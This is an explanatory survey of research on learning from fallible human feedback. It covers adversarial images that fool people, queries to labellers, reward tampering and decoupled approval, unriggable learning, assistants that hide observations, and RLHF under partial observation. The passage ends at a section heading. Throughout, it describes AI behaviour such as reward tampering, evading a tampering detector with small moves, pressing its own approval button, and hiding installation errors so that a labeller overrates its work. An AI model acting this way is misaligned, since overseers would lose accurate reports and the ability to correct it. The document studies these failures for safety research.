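Other researchers doubt that people and networks agree much on adversarial images. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined experiments in which people match strange patterns and textures to a machine's labels. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone, had found that people can anticipate those labels, but Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer. These experiments don't test whether the images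 fool people, since someone can guess what a machine will call a picture without being fooled by it.

### Robust networks and unhurried viewers

Altered pictures had stronger effects on people when researchers calculated the changes with adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered pictures for 200 milliseconds, with no flashing patterns afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Random changes of the same size don't affect what people see, and changes calculated with an ordinary network had little effect. With an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of answers no longer named the original animal. In a separate test, 60 per cent named the animal the researchers had chosen, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100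 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Training had removed the failures that people easily see through, and a search for the remaining ones found pictures that also changed people's answers. With each round of retraining, labellers may therefore be unable to recognise a larger share of the failures that remain.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found signs of this in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Attacks fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Of these, 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, judging by the answers of three team members and GPT-4. In 39 per cent of the 727, about 280 pictures, most of the human viewers made the same wrong choice as the network. Three viewers, all from the research team, are a small sample, but *A Note on Implementation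 Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports informally that attacks of the same strength "not infrequently" changed what people saw.

The correct label for those pictures is also in doubt. Adversarial training on photographs usually keeps the original's label, so a picture that began as a horse is still labelled "horse" even if everybody now sees a deer. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create such cases. The old label may then be wrong, because the pixels now show a deer. But a plastic strawberry stays plastic no matter how closely it resembles fruit, so a label based on its origin is correct.

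The brief-viewing experiments show that a program can find changes to a picture that push people towards a chosen mistake, without measuring anything about those people. They don't show that careful labellers make the same mistakes. The labeller in the backflip experiment worked quickly but still averaged up to four seconds an answer, about 60 times as long as Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture. A strawberry labeller could also walk round the pedestal and pick the object up.

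In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two adversarially trained networks to confident and opposite answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers, taking as much time as they wanted. A network's answers matched theirs between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, whereas the majority vote of other viewers matched them at least 85 per cent of the time.

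The average of 50 per cent follows from the design, because a viewer who must choose between two opposite answers agrees with exactly one network. The researchers found that none of the four networks did noticeably better than the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better were no closer to human judgement.

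Unhurried people therefore still give consistent answers on many of the cases that adversarially trained networks get wrong, so the loop could use their labels if the search found those cases. But people can agree on a wrong label, as they would if shown a good plastic strawberry. The programs in all these experiments searched for weaknesses in networks, and any effect on people was a by-product. By contrast, a learner that makes objects while a person labels them can use her answers to guide its next attempt.

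## Asking the labeller about new cases

A learner could also find out which concept the trainers meant by choosing new cases and asking the labeller about them. These cases are called queries. Researchers have studied learning from queries since the 1980s, mostly assuming that the answers are true.

### Cases on which the hypotheses disagree

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes several kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner picks any case and asks whether it belongs to the target concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies a case that the rule gets wrong.

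Well-chosen membership queries can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, and the learner can always find a case that splits the surviving rules evenly between yes and no. Each answer then removes half of them, so ten queries are enough to find the right rule. Random examples are slower. The customs official needed 55 searches to find a rule that was only roughly right. But even splits don't always exist. If each rule picks out a single object from 1,000, every "no" removes just one rule, and the learner may need 999 queries.

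Active learning puts this idea into practice. In its most researched form, according to *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021), the learner has a pool of unlabelled cases and repeatedly asks about the one that should teach it the most. The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, picks the case whose label the learner is least certain about.

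This method makes the strawberry learner ask about lookalikes. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 90 per cent to "real strawberry", 9 per cent to "what the labeller believes is a strawberry" and 1 per cent to "button pressed". Suppose also that the label matches the correct hypothesis's prediction 98 per cent of the time. All three hypotheses predict a press for an ordinary strawberry, so the learner's uncertainty about that label (its entropy) is only 0.14 bits. For a convincing plastic strawberry, the first hypothesis predicts no press and the other two predict one. This raises the uncertainty to 0.52 bits, so the learner asks about the plastic strawberry.

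The first two hypotheses disagree only where the labeller's belief is false, so a learner that looks for cases to tell them apart is looking for cases where she is mistaken. The number of such cases it can find is limited if it must choose from a fixed pool, but not if it can make its own objects.

### When the answers are wrong

Angluin, Krikis, Sloan and Turán (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, studied a labeller who gives wrong answers on a set of cases chosen by an adversary. They allowed the learner more time if that set takes longer to describe. They showed that an efficient learner can still find the target exactly for many kinds of concept, including decision trees and finite automata (simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols). Their general result covers any class that can be learned efficiently from truthful answers, as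 long as adding a short list of exceptions to a concept in the class gives another concept in the class.

The proof relies on equivalence queries that the teacher always answers correctly, which a fallible labeller may not be able to do. If lies about plastic fruit have led the learner to the rule "anything that looks like a strawberry", it can propose that rule and receive a true counterexample from the teacher. A labeller who accepted the fakes because she can't tell plastic from fruit would have no such counterexample to give, so she would accept the rule too.

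Work on active learning has mostly tried to find a better person to ask. Herde and colleagues compare about 60 methods that drop at least one of the field's usual assumptions, such as that a single annotator is always available and always right. Some estimate how accurate each annotator is on each kind of case. Others accept replies such as "I have no idea!" or ask for comments on a rule the learner has inferred. In *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023), the system sees a junior doctor's diagnoses and can accept each one, replace it with its own, or ask a senior doctor at a penalty. It learns the right diagnosis only when it asks the senior doctor.

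These methods work if somebody knows the answer. Jarrett and colleagues treat the senior doctor's decision as the truth, and for strawberries the equivalent would be an expert who cuts the fruit open.

### An experiment that presses the button

The learner could try to find out by experiment which hypothesis is correct. It makes a convincing plastic strawberry and puts it on the pedestal, and the labeller presses the button. This result has a probability of 2 per cent under "real strawberry" and 98 per cent under each of the other two hypotheses. The learner then clears the pedestal in full view of the labeller and presses the button itself. Only "button pressed" predicts the resulting positive label.

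Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to the result, then rescales the three so that they add up to 100 per cent:

| | Real strawberry | Believed strawberry | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiments | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After the labeller approves the fake | 16% | 76% | 8% |
| After the learner presses the button | 3% | 15% | 82% |

Two experiments have raised the probability of the "button pressed" hypothesis from 1 per cent to about 82 per cent. Labelling more ordinary strawberries can't reverse this, because all three hypotheses predict the same labels for them. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that tests on real examples always favour the concept further downstream.

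He argues that the problem arises because the experiment affects the channel meant to carry the answer. The trainers set up the button so that a press would convey what they meant, but when the learner presses it, the press shows only that the learner did so. This is the same mistake as holding a match under a thermometer to find out whether the day is warm.

The mistake in the calculation is in the probabilities of 2 and 98 per cent. If the hypotheses concern what the trainers meant, the learner's own press was certain under all three, so it favours none of them. Similarly, a labeller fooled by the fake will press the button whether the trainers meant real strawberries or only convincing ones. A learner that accounted for this would stay at 90, 9 and 1 per cent. It would avoid the wrong conclusion but learn nothing from its experiments. To make progress, it needs a query whose answer depends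 on what the trainers meant.

### Asking which concept was meant

Yudkowsky calls one approach ambiguity identification. When the learner detects that several concepts fit its training data, it asks its trainers which one they meant, for example "Did you mean strawberries, or things that make people think they are strawberries?" Suppose the learner gives "real strawberry" a probability of 90 per cent and assumes that the trainers' replies are right 98 per cent of the time. If they reply that they meant real strawberries, the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. The trainers can answer without inspecting any fruit, because they know what they meant even when they can't recognise an instance.

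But the learner has to ask the question in terms the labellers understand, and it may represent the two concepts as patterns of numbers that correspond to no English phrase. If it attaches the word "strawberry" to the believed concept, it will take "real strawberries, please" as confirmation of the wrong concept. The wording also matters, because most people would say yes if asked whether they want an object that convinces everyone in the room that it is a strawberry. They would assume that the object would be a real strawberry.

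Like a button press, a spoken reply is an effect of what the trainers meant. If training rewards the learner for predicting replies, the concept "whatever gets them to say yes" fits the replies as well as "button pressed" fits the button presses. The 99.8 per cent figure assumes that the learner treats the reply as evidence about the trainers' intentions and hasn't influenced what they say.

### Labelling imagined cases

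The other form of ambiguity identification that Yudkowsky suggests uses hypothetical cases. The learner describes an object in detail and from several points of view, and the labeller says whether it would count. For example, the learner might ask her to suppose that the thing on the pedestal is moulded plastic and that nobody in the room can tell. She answers that it wouldn't count. The same object on a real pedestal would have fooled her because she couldn't have seen that it was plastic, but the description includes that fact.

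In Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a system called ReQueST applies hypothetical queries to the training of agents:

1. Engineers train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, so that the system can predict what actions would lead to.
2. The system uses the model to compose an imaginary course of behaviour.
3. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
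4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Their average prediction serves as the reward model, and the process returns to step 2.
5. Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, an agent plans its actions to score highly on it.

In step 2, the system searches for the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of τ according to the environment model, λ sets how realistic the query must be, and J measures how useful it would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. One looks for behaviour on which the networks disagree. Another looks for high predicted reward, in the hope of exposing bad behaviour that the reward model overrates. The third looks for low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the last looks for behaviour unlike anything in earlier queries.

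One test of ReQueST used a simulated agent that moves around a square containing a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner furthest from the trap. With two comparison methods, the labeller was asked only about places the agent had been, so the methods never learnt about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time when later started next to it. With ReQueST, the labeller was asked about imagined positions all over the square. Its reward model classified every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

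The search for high predicted reward also found an error before it could do harm. In the training examples, moving up and to the right led to the goal, and the reward model predicted that going past the goal would be better still. ReQueST queried the labeller about the far corner, and the label "neutral" corrected the mistake. The method is most useful when the agent will meet situations that were absent from training. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than querying the labeller about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

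A program, not a person, supplied the labels in these tests. It looked up the true reward, so lookalikes could not have fooled it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with human contractors, who provided both the recorded behaviour and the labels. Their agent learnt to collect objects in a three-dimensional world and behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. People can evidently label imagined video well enough for a task of that kind.

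Asking about imagined cases protects the button, because nothing in an imagined scene can press the real one. The labeller can still be fooled, depending on what she is shown. An imagined picture of a good plastic strawberry looks just like one of a real strawberry. If she approves it, the search for high predicted reward has found another fake that fools her, and her label adds it to the training data. The query has to include the fact that the object is plastic, which pictures may not be able to convey.

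Descriptions can also mislead. The learner may leave out the material because its model of the environment doesn't represent it, or because its training rewarded descriptions that people liked. Even if most of its descriptions are accurate, a learner that searches through a million of them for the one that will get the highest approval will tend to choose one that makes an object sound better than it is. (Getting a learner to report what it knows is a separate problem.) A longer description is likely to omit less, but it takes more effort to read.

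The realism setting λ involves a similar compromise. A low value lets the search reach unusual cases, where new kinds of fake would be. In a car-racing game, however, an unconstrained search produced clips too strange to understand, and the system did best when its queries had to follow the environment model's predictions. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that a user may be unable to judge behaviour in a long, complicated task, such as running a public transport system.

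### Scoring an action other than the one taken

The learner's button press was misleading because the action produced its own label. Decoupled feedback prevents this by asking the labeller about one action while the learner carries out another. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) proposed an early version, in which the learner gets feedback about situations other than the one it is in.

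*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for neural networks. The labeller gives each proposed action an approval score that takes the action's long-term consequences into account. In principle the learner could ask about an action and wait for the score before acting, so that no action could affect its own score, but it would then have to wait for a person at every step. Instead, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks about the other. It trains only on the score of the action it asked about.

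Suppose the learner can either fetch a strawberry, which the labeller scores at 1, or tamper with the scoring equipment, which she scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 points to whatever score comes back next. Under ordinary training, tampering earns 10 points and fetching earns 1, so the learner learns to prefer tampering. With decoupled feedback, a learner that tampers half the time raises the scores for both actions by 5 points on average. Answers to questions about fetching then average 6 points and answers to questions about tampering average 5, which keeps fetching ahead by 1, as the labeller intended.

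The proof generalises this example. Write δ(s, k) for the labeller's true score for action k in situation s, c for the points that tampering adds, and π(k | s) for the probability that the policy chooses k. A standard training method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the observed score times ∇ log π(k | s), which is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the learner chooses k independently of the action it carries out, the average change is

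E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so any increase in some is balanced by a decrease in others, and the average of ∇ log π is zero. The second term is therefore zero, which removes the effect of tampering. The labeller doesn't need to detect the tampering or even know that it is possible.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's score, and the agent can change the score by pushing the blocks. These are some of the results:

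| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks still does so about 6 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that considers only its next score has no reason to look for the blocks, so it moved them only when it came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. These figures are for one training algorithm; with another, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

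The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learnt to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The mathematical guarantee covers only tampering that changes every score by the same amount. According to Uesato and colleagues, Everitt's group had already proved that no learner can cope with every kind of corruption. For instance, if tampering replaces all the scores with the same number, they no longer contain any information. The guarantee also fails for actions that raise the scores only for questions about themselves, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing. Suppose the learner tampers by leaving the labeller a persuasive note in praise of tampering, worth 10 points only on questions about tampering. If it tampers in more than a tenth of its steps, those questions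 average more than 1 point, and training makes tampering more frequent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if such actions start out rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

Decoupling also relies on accurate scores from the labeller. She would give "make a realistic plastic strawberry" a low score, but she may have no idea how to score "run moulding program 7". She has to judge some actions without seeing their results, which may be harder than judging what she has just watched. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards scored the actions. Yudkowsky suggested that a toy version of the strawberry problem should include a labeller who makes regular mistakes and a way for the learner to press the button. The apple world has something like the button, but its labeller doesn't make those mistakes.

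### Goals that the learner's actions can't change

Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) asked what a learning process needs if the learner acts while still working out its goal. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* treats a learning process as a rule that takes the history h of the learner's actions and observations and assigns a probability ρ(R | h) to each possible reward function R. The paper defines two properties such a rule can have.

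A learning process is unriggable if the learner can't change, on average, what it will conclude. Formally, the expected value of ρ(R | h) must be the same for every policy. The strawberry learner's first calculation doesn't meet this condition. The learner expects to give "button pressed" a probability of 1 per cent if it plans to watch ordinary strawberries, but 82 per cent if it plans to make a fake that it knows will work and then press the button. If it would find the button goal easier to satisfy, it has a reason to choose the second plan.

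The stronger property, uninfluenceability, requires the goal to depend on facts that are already settled. Each possible environment μ comes with a fixed probability η(R | μ) for each reward function, and the learner only finds out which environment it is in:

ρ(R | h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) η(R | μ).

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. A learner that uses Bayes' rule expects its probability for each environment to stay the same on average, whatever it plans to do. If it expected an experiment to raise a probability, it should already have raised it. Since η is fixed, the expected probability of each reward function can't change either.

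The reverse doesn't hold in general, although Armstrong and his co-authors proved that it does if the set of possible environments is rich enough. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the learner can either ask the labeller which one she meant or choose one by tossing a coin. Each goal has an expected probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But a learner that tosses the coin may adopt a goal the labeller would have rejected.

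The corrected version of the strawberry calculation is uninfluenceable. It treats what the trainers meant as a fact about the past, and neither experiment changed the figures of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. But somebody still has to specify η, the link between facts and goals. They could define the goal as whatever the labeller would have said on the first morning, before the learner did anything. That definition is safe from later manipulation, but it includes any mistake she would have made that morning.

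The definition also admits some bad learners. A learner that is certain from the start that its goal is to have the button pressed satisfies it trivially, since nothing the learner does will change that certainty. Uninfluenceability stops a learner from steering its own learning process, but the trainers still have to ensure that η specifies the right goal.

### When a helpful assistant hides things

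An assistant can interfere with a person's observations without having bad goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, and each of them sees only part of the situation. The assistant interferes with an observation when it could have taken another action that had the same effects and reward but gave the person more information.

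If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, it never needs to interfere. Suppose it installs some software with a 50 per cent chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without an error log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person does nothing and scores 0. The best assistant therefore turns on the error log, which lets the person run the experiment only when the installation worked and gain half a point on average.

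Private knowledge can change this. In another example, a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the system. If it can't tell the person, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The shorter list gives less information on its own, but a person who knows the assistant's policy can infer from it which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies without interference in this second sense, where the person takes the whole policy into account. They also prove that if the assistant can send messages freely, there is a best pair of strategies in which it leaves the list unchanged.

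The second reason to interfere is to ask the person about a new kind of case. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics, and it doesn't know which kind the person prefers. So it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and sees which one the person picks. Like the plastic strawberry, this query misrepresents the case, but here the deception is meant to benefit the person.

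Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't remove this incentive, because only the person has the missing information. The person could signal it by deliberately picking the less attractive computer according to an agreed code, but people don't normally choose that way. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions is enough to remove the incentive. The person can then state the preference, choose normally and take observations at face value, and the assistant does not need to interfere.

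The third reason is human error, which matters even when neither side has private information. Suppose a command has two possible settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual gives the better setting and its value, while a summary gives only the better setting. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person who reads the manual chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when 1 point is at stake and 99.9 per cent of the time when 7 are, for an average of 3.86 points. A person who reads the summary expects a difference of 4 points, so they choose correctly 98 per cent of the time and average 3.93 points. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual and providing the summary.

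This last result depends heavily on the Boltzmann model of error, which does not account for people resenting that they weren't given the manual. Emmons and colleagues did not test their results on people. In their simulated shopping game, hiding products was never worthwhile when the assistant had no private information, and it was worthwhile more often as the assistant learnt more. They warn that real communication takes time and that the two sides may misunderstand each other, so the result their theorems give for a perfect channel is not guaranteed in a chat window.

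### An assistant that decides when to ask

If the learner has information that the person can't see, it may be best placed to decide when she should look more closely. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI system proposes an action and either carries it out or asks the person. At the same time, she decides whether to trust the system or oversee it. She can change the action only if the system asks, so safety depends on whether it does.

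Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on both sides. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, which the floor operator can't see. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard like this. For her, the grab is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and costs 840 if it isn't, so she expects an average of

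0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

An operator who relies on that average would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, and the robot can predict that she won't intervene, so it doesn't ask. It pulls down the shelf, even though it knew this would happen and shares her interest in avoiding it.

The result changes if she and the robot agree that it asks only when it has found a hazard. She can then infer from the question that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the robot. The robot puts the chance that she minds the hazard at one half, so each question avoids an expected loss of 420 points but uses up 100. Averaged over safe and unsafe shelves, the agreement adds 96 points a round. Asking raises the expected score whenever the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent, however rare hazards are. Without the agreement, she steps in only if she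 already thinks a hazard is more than 34 per cent likely.

The agreement works only if the robot doesn't ask about everything. If it also asked about sound shelves, the operator would learn nothing from a question and would go back to her estimate of 30 per cent. This is a practical objection to systems that request confirmation at every step.

An operator who at first ignores the questions can still learn over repeated rounds. She may see enough fallen loads to change her estimate, or the robot can keep asking about hazards until she realises what the questions mean. Tong has not worked out the best combination of the two. The model also leaves out lasting damage, since each round starts afresh.

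All of this assumes that the robot and the operator share the same reward. If a learner has instead come to aim at the labeller's approval, and it asks only when something is wrong, then asking about a convincing plastic strawberry it has made would reveal the fake, so it does better by not asking.

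## What feedback training rewards when the labeller sees only part

The warehouse robot had the same goal as its operator, and the only problem was how they shared information. In RLHF, the learner's reward comes from the labeller's comparisons, which depend on what she could see. Lang and colleagues worked out what this reward favours when the learner sees everything and the labeller doesn't. They kept the other assumptions of the standard account, so any new failure comes from the labeller's limited view.

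### The observation return

Let s be a complete course of events and O(s) what the labeller sees of it, such as a log file or the view from one camera. Several courses of events may look the same to her. After seeing o, she gives each possibility s′ a probability B(s′ | o), and she values what she saw at the average true return over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

When the labeller sees only part of what happens, feedback training rewards the observation return, which is the return the labeller expects given what they see. Suppose a real strawberry is worth 10 points and a plastic one nothing, and the labeller thinks an object that looks like a strawberry has a 95 per cent chance of being real. A real strawberry and a perfect plastic copy then both have an observation return of 9.5.

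Lang and colleagues assume that the labeller chooses between clips by the Boltzmann formula, with the observation return G_obs in place of the true return G. Standard RLHF is built on the assumption that she saw everything, so it fits differences in observation returns as if they were differences in true returns. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs up to an added constant. Training then pushes the policy π towards the highest average observation return, J_obs(π), instead of the highest average true return, J(π).

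The derivation requires deterministic observations: the same course of events must always look the same, though different events may look alike, as the two strawberries do. If appearances vary at random, the choice probabilities average over them, and inverting the sigmoid no longer recovers the average return. Suppose a clip looks either equal to its rival or 6 points better, with equal chances. With β = 1, the labeller prefers it 75 per cent of the time, so the learner would infer a difference of 1.1 points, although the average is 3.

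### Two ways to look better

The labeller can err in either direction about a course of events. Her overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

The labeller overestimates the plastic strawberry by 9.5 points and underestimates the real one by 0.5. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average overestimate and the average underestimate over everything policy π does.

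A learner can improve its apparent performance by increasing the labeller's overestimation or by reducing her underestimation. Lang and colleagues define a failure of each kind by comparison with a policy π* that maximises the true return:

- Under deceptive inflation, a policy has a higher Ē⁺ than π* and also a higher J_obs.
- Under overjustification, a policy has a lower Ē⁻ than π* and also a lower J.

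Filan (2024) interviewed Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, in *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with memories of childhood chores. Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation, because it made the house look cleaner than it was. He overjustified when he went out of his way to carry the broom through the living room so that his parents would see him working. This corrected their low opinion of his efforts, but it slowed the cleaning and interrupted their television. Filan compared it to costly signalling in economics, where someone takes on a burden to prove a real quality. Emmons noted that in his example the burden falls on the parents.

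The comparison with π* is needed because overestimation alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the labeller overestimates the best available action because they can't distinguish its result from a better one that is rarely attainable.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.5, the paper's main result on these failures, applies when observations are deterministic. If a policy π* maximises J but not J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, then relative to π*, π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

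The proof rests on one identity. For any course of events, at most one of the two errors is above zero, and

E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).

Averaging over everything a policy does gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Switching from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up by the same amount, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower J is called overjustification.

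The argument applies to any two policies where one looks better and the other is better, however they arose. It therefore classifies failures but doesn't predict how often RLHF will produce them or how severe they will be. Excluding policies that maximise both J and J_obs also matters, because if π* looked just as good as π_obs, the learner might choose the worse policy by chance. That choice would not count as deceptive inflation, which requires a strictly higher J_obs.

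### Hidden error messages

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with a software agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The labeller reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation 10 and a failed one −5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with an option that discards error messages. Successes still appear in the log, but failures do not, and the labeller would deduct a further r points for this concealment if she knew about it.

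When the log ends after the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, which adds no reward, or hidden a failure, which reduces the reward by 5 + r. If the labeller assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure, she expects a reward of −p_H(5 + r) from whatever happened after the drivers.

The table assumes that installation succeeds half the time and that r = 1. It leaves out the point for the drivers, because all three policies earn it.

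| Policy | True return | Observation return at 50% suspicion | Observation return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

At 50 per cent suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. That policy looks 1 point better to the labeller than honest logging but is actually half a point worse, so the labeller's average overestimation rises by 1.5 points.

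The two installation policies differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure looks worth −5 and a silent one −p_H(5 + r), so the learner hides its errors whenever

p_H < 5/(5 + r).

For r = 1, the threshold is 83 per cent, so a labeller who thinks that 75 per cent of silent logs conceal a failure will still train the agent to conceal failures. If she minds concealment more, less suspicion prevents it, and at r = 5 the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The threshold does not depend on the chance of a successful installation.

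Greater suspicion can cause the opposite failure, called overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten. An attempt with honest logging then has an average return of −3.5, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But at 90 per cent suspicion, stopping looks worth −5.4 to the labeller. RLHF therefore selects the attempt with honest logging, because even a visible failure shows the labeller that the agent isn't hiding one.

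Making the labeller less suspicious doesn't help, because below the threshold the agent attempts the installation and hides the errors. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, RLHF fails to find the right policy whatever the labeller believes about silent logs. If the agent hides errors, a failed attempt looks the same to the labeller as stopping and a successful one looks much better, so attempting always looks better on average.

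### Needless logs

In the other example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to it. A "verbose" option also records success, but the labeller dislikes the long output, which subtracts r points. Success earns 5 points before this deduction, and failure loses 1.

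When the log ends after the Python installation, the labeller assigns probability p_D to a silent success, so she values this silence at 5p_D. The figures below again assume a 50 per cent chance of success and r = 1, and cover only what happens after that installation.

| Policy | True return | Observation return at 10% trust | Observation return at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
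| Install NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A sceptical labeller gets verbose logs that she didn't want, which is overjustification. A trusting one gets an agent that skips NumPy and leaves her to assume that it installed the library. If p is the chance of success, verbose logging has an average return of p(6 − r) − 1, so the learned policy switches at

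p_D = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5,

or 30 per cent trust with these figures.

Default logging is the best policy, but it never looks best to the labeller, whatever their level of trust. Its successes look the same as stopping and its failures are visible, so stopping always looks better. This example therefore has no safe level of trust between "too trusting" and "too sceptical", though those terms may suggest one.

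Filan suggested that some overjustification may be worth having, because people who design the next agent benefit from knowing what the current one did. That seems reasonable for the verbose logs, which lose the agent half a point and show whether NumPy is present. It is less persuasive for the CUDA installation that was likely to fail, where the agent gave up 3.5 points mainly to refute a suspicion.

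The definition of overjustification also covers a case that the name describes badly. At 90 per cent trust, the agent that skips NumPy exhibits deceptive inflation, but Lang and colleagues also classify it as overjustifying. With default logging, the labeller would have underestimated the agent by a quarter of a point on average. Skipping NumPy removes that error and lowers the true return, which satisfies the definition. The agent justifies nothing, though, because it reduces underestimation only by leaving no good work for the labeller to miss.

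### Checking the thresholds by simulation

Lang and colleagues tested the two formulas by training agents across a range of penalties and beliefs, with the chance of success fixed at one half. They computed the choice probabilities of a simulated labeller, fitted a reward model to them and calculated the best policy for that model. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched the formula in all but four cases, where the agent chose verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop.

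A likely cause is the form of the reward model. The derivation allows any value for a whole sequence of events, but the simulated model could only add up one number for each state. Such sums can reproduce the observation return in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy one. In the NumPy example, a visible failure should score 1 point below stopping if the agent skipped Python, and 1 + 5p_D points below if it installed Python first. With a single number for failure, the fitted penalty falls between these two values. It is therefore too small for failures after installing Python, which favours verbose logging.

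These simulations confirm the algebra and show that an ordinary fitting procedure can find the predicted policies in a tiny environment. They don't show what people believe when they read a silent log.

### Training without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy to make the preferred responses more likely. The problem remains because DPO uses the same comparisons. In the CUDA example at 50 per cent suspicion, the labeller values a hidden failure at −3 and a logged one at −5. With β = 1, the labeller prefers the hidden failure 88 per cent of the time, so DPO makes the command that hides it more likely.

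Lang and colleagues reach the general conclusion through a theorem by Hejna and Sadigh on inverse preference learning, a family of methods that includes DPO. These methods converge on a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best matches the labeller's choices. If she based those choices on partial observations, the implicit return is again G_obs.

### A labeller who knows the policy

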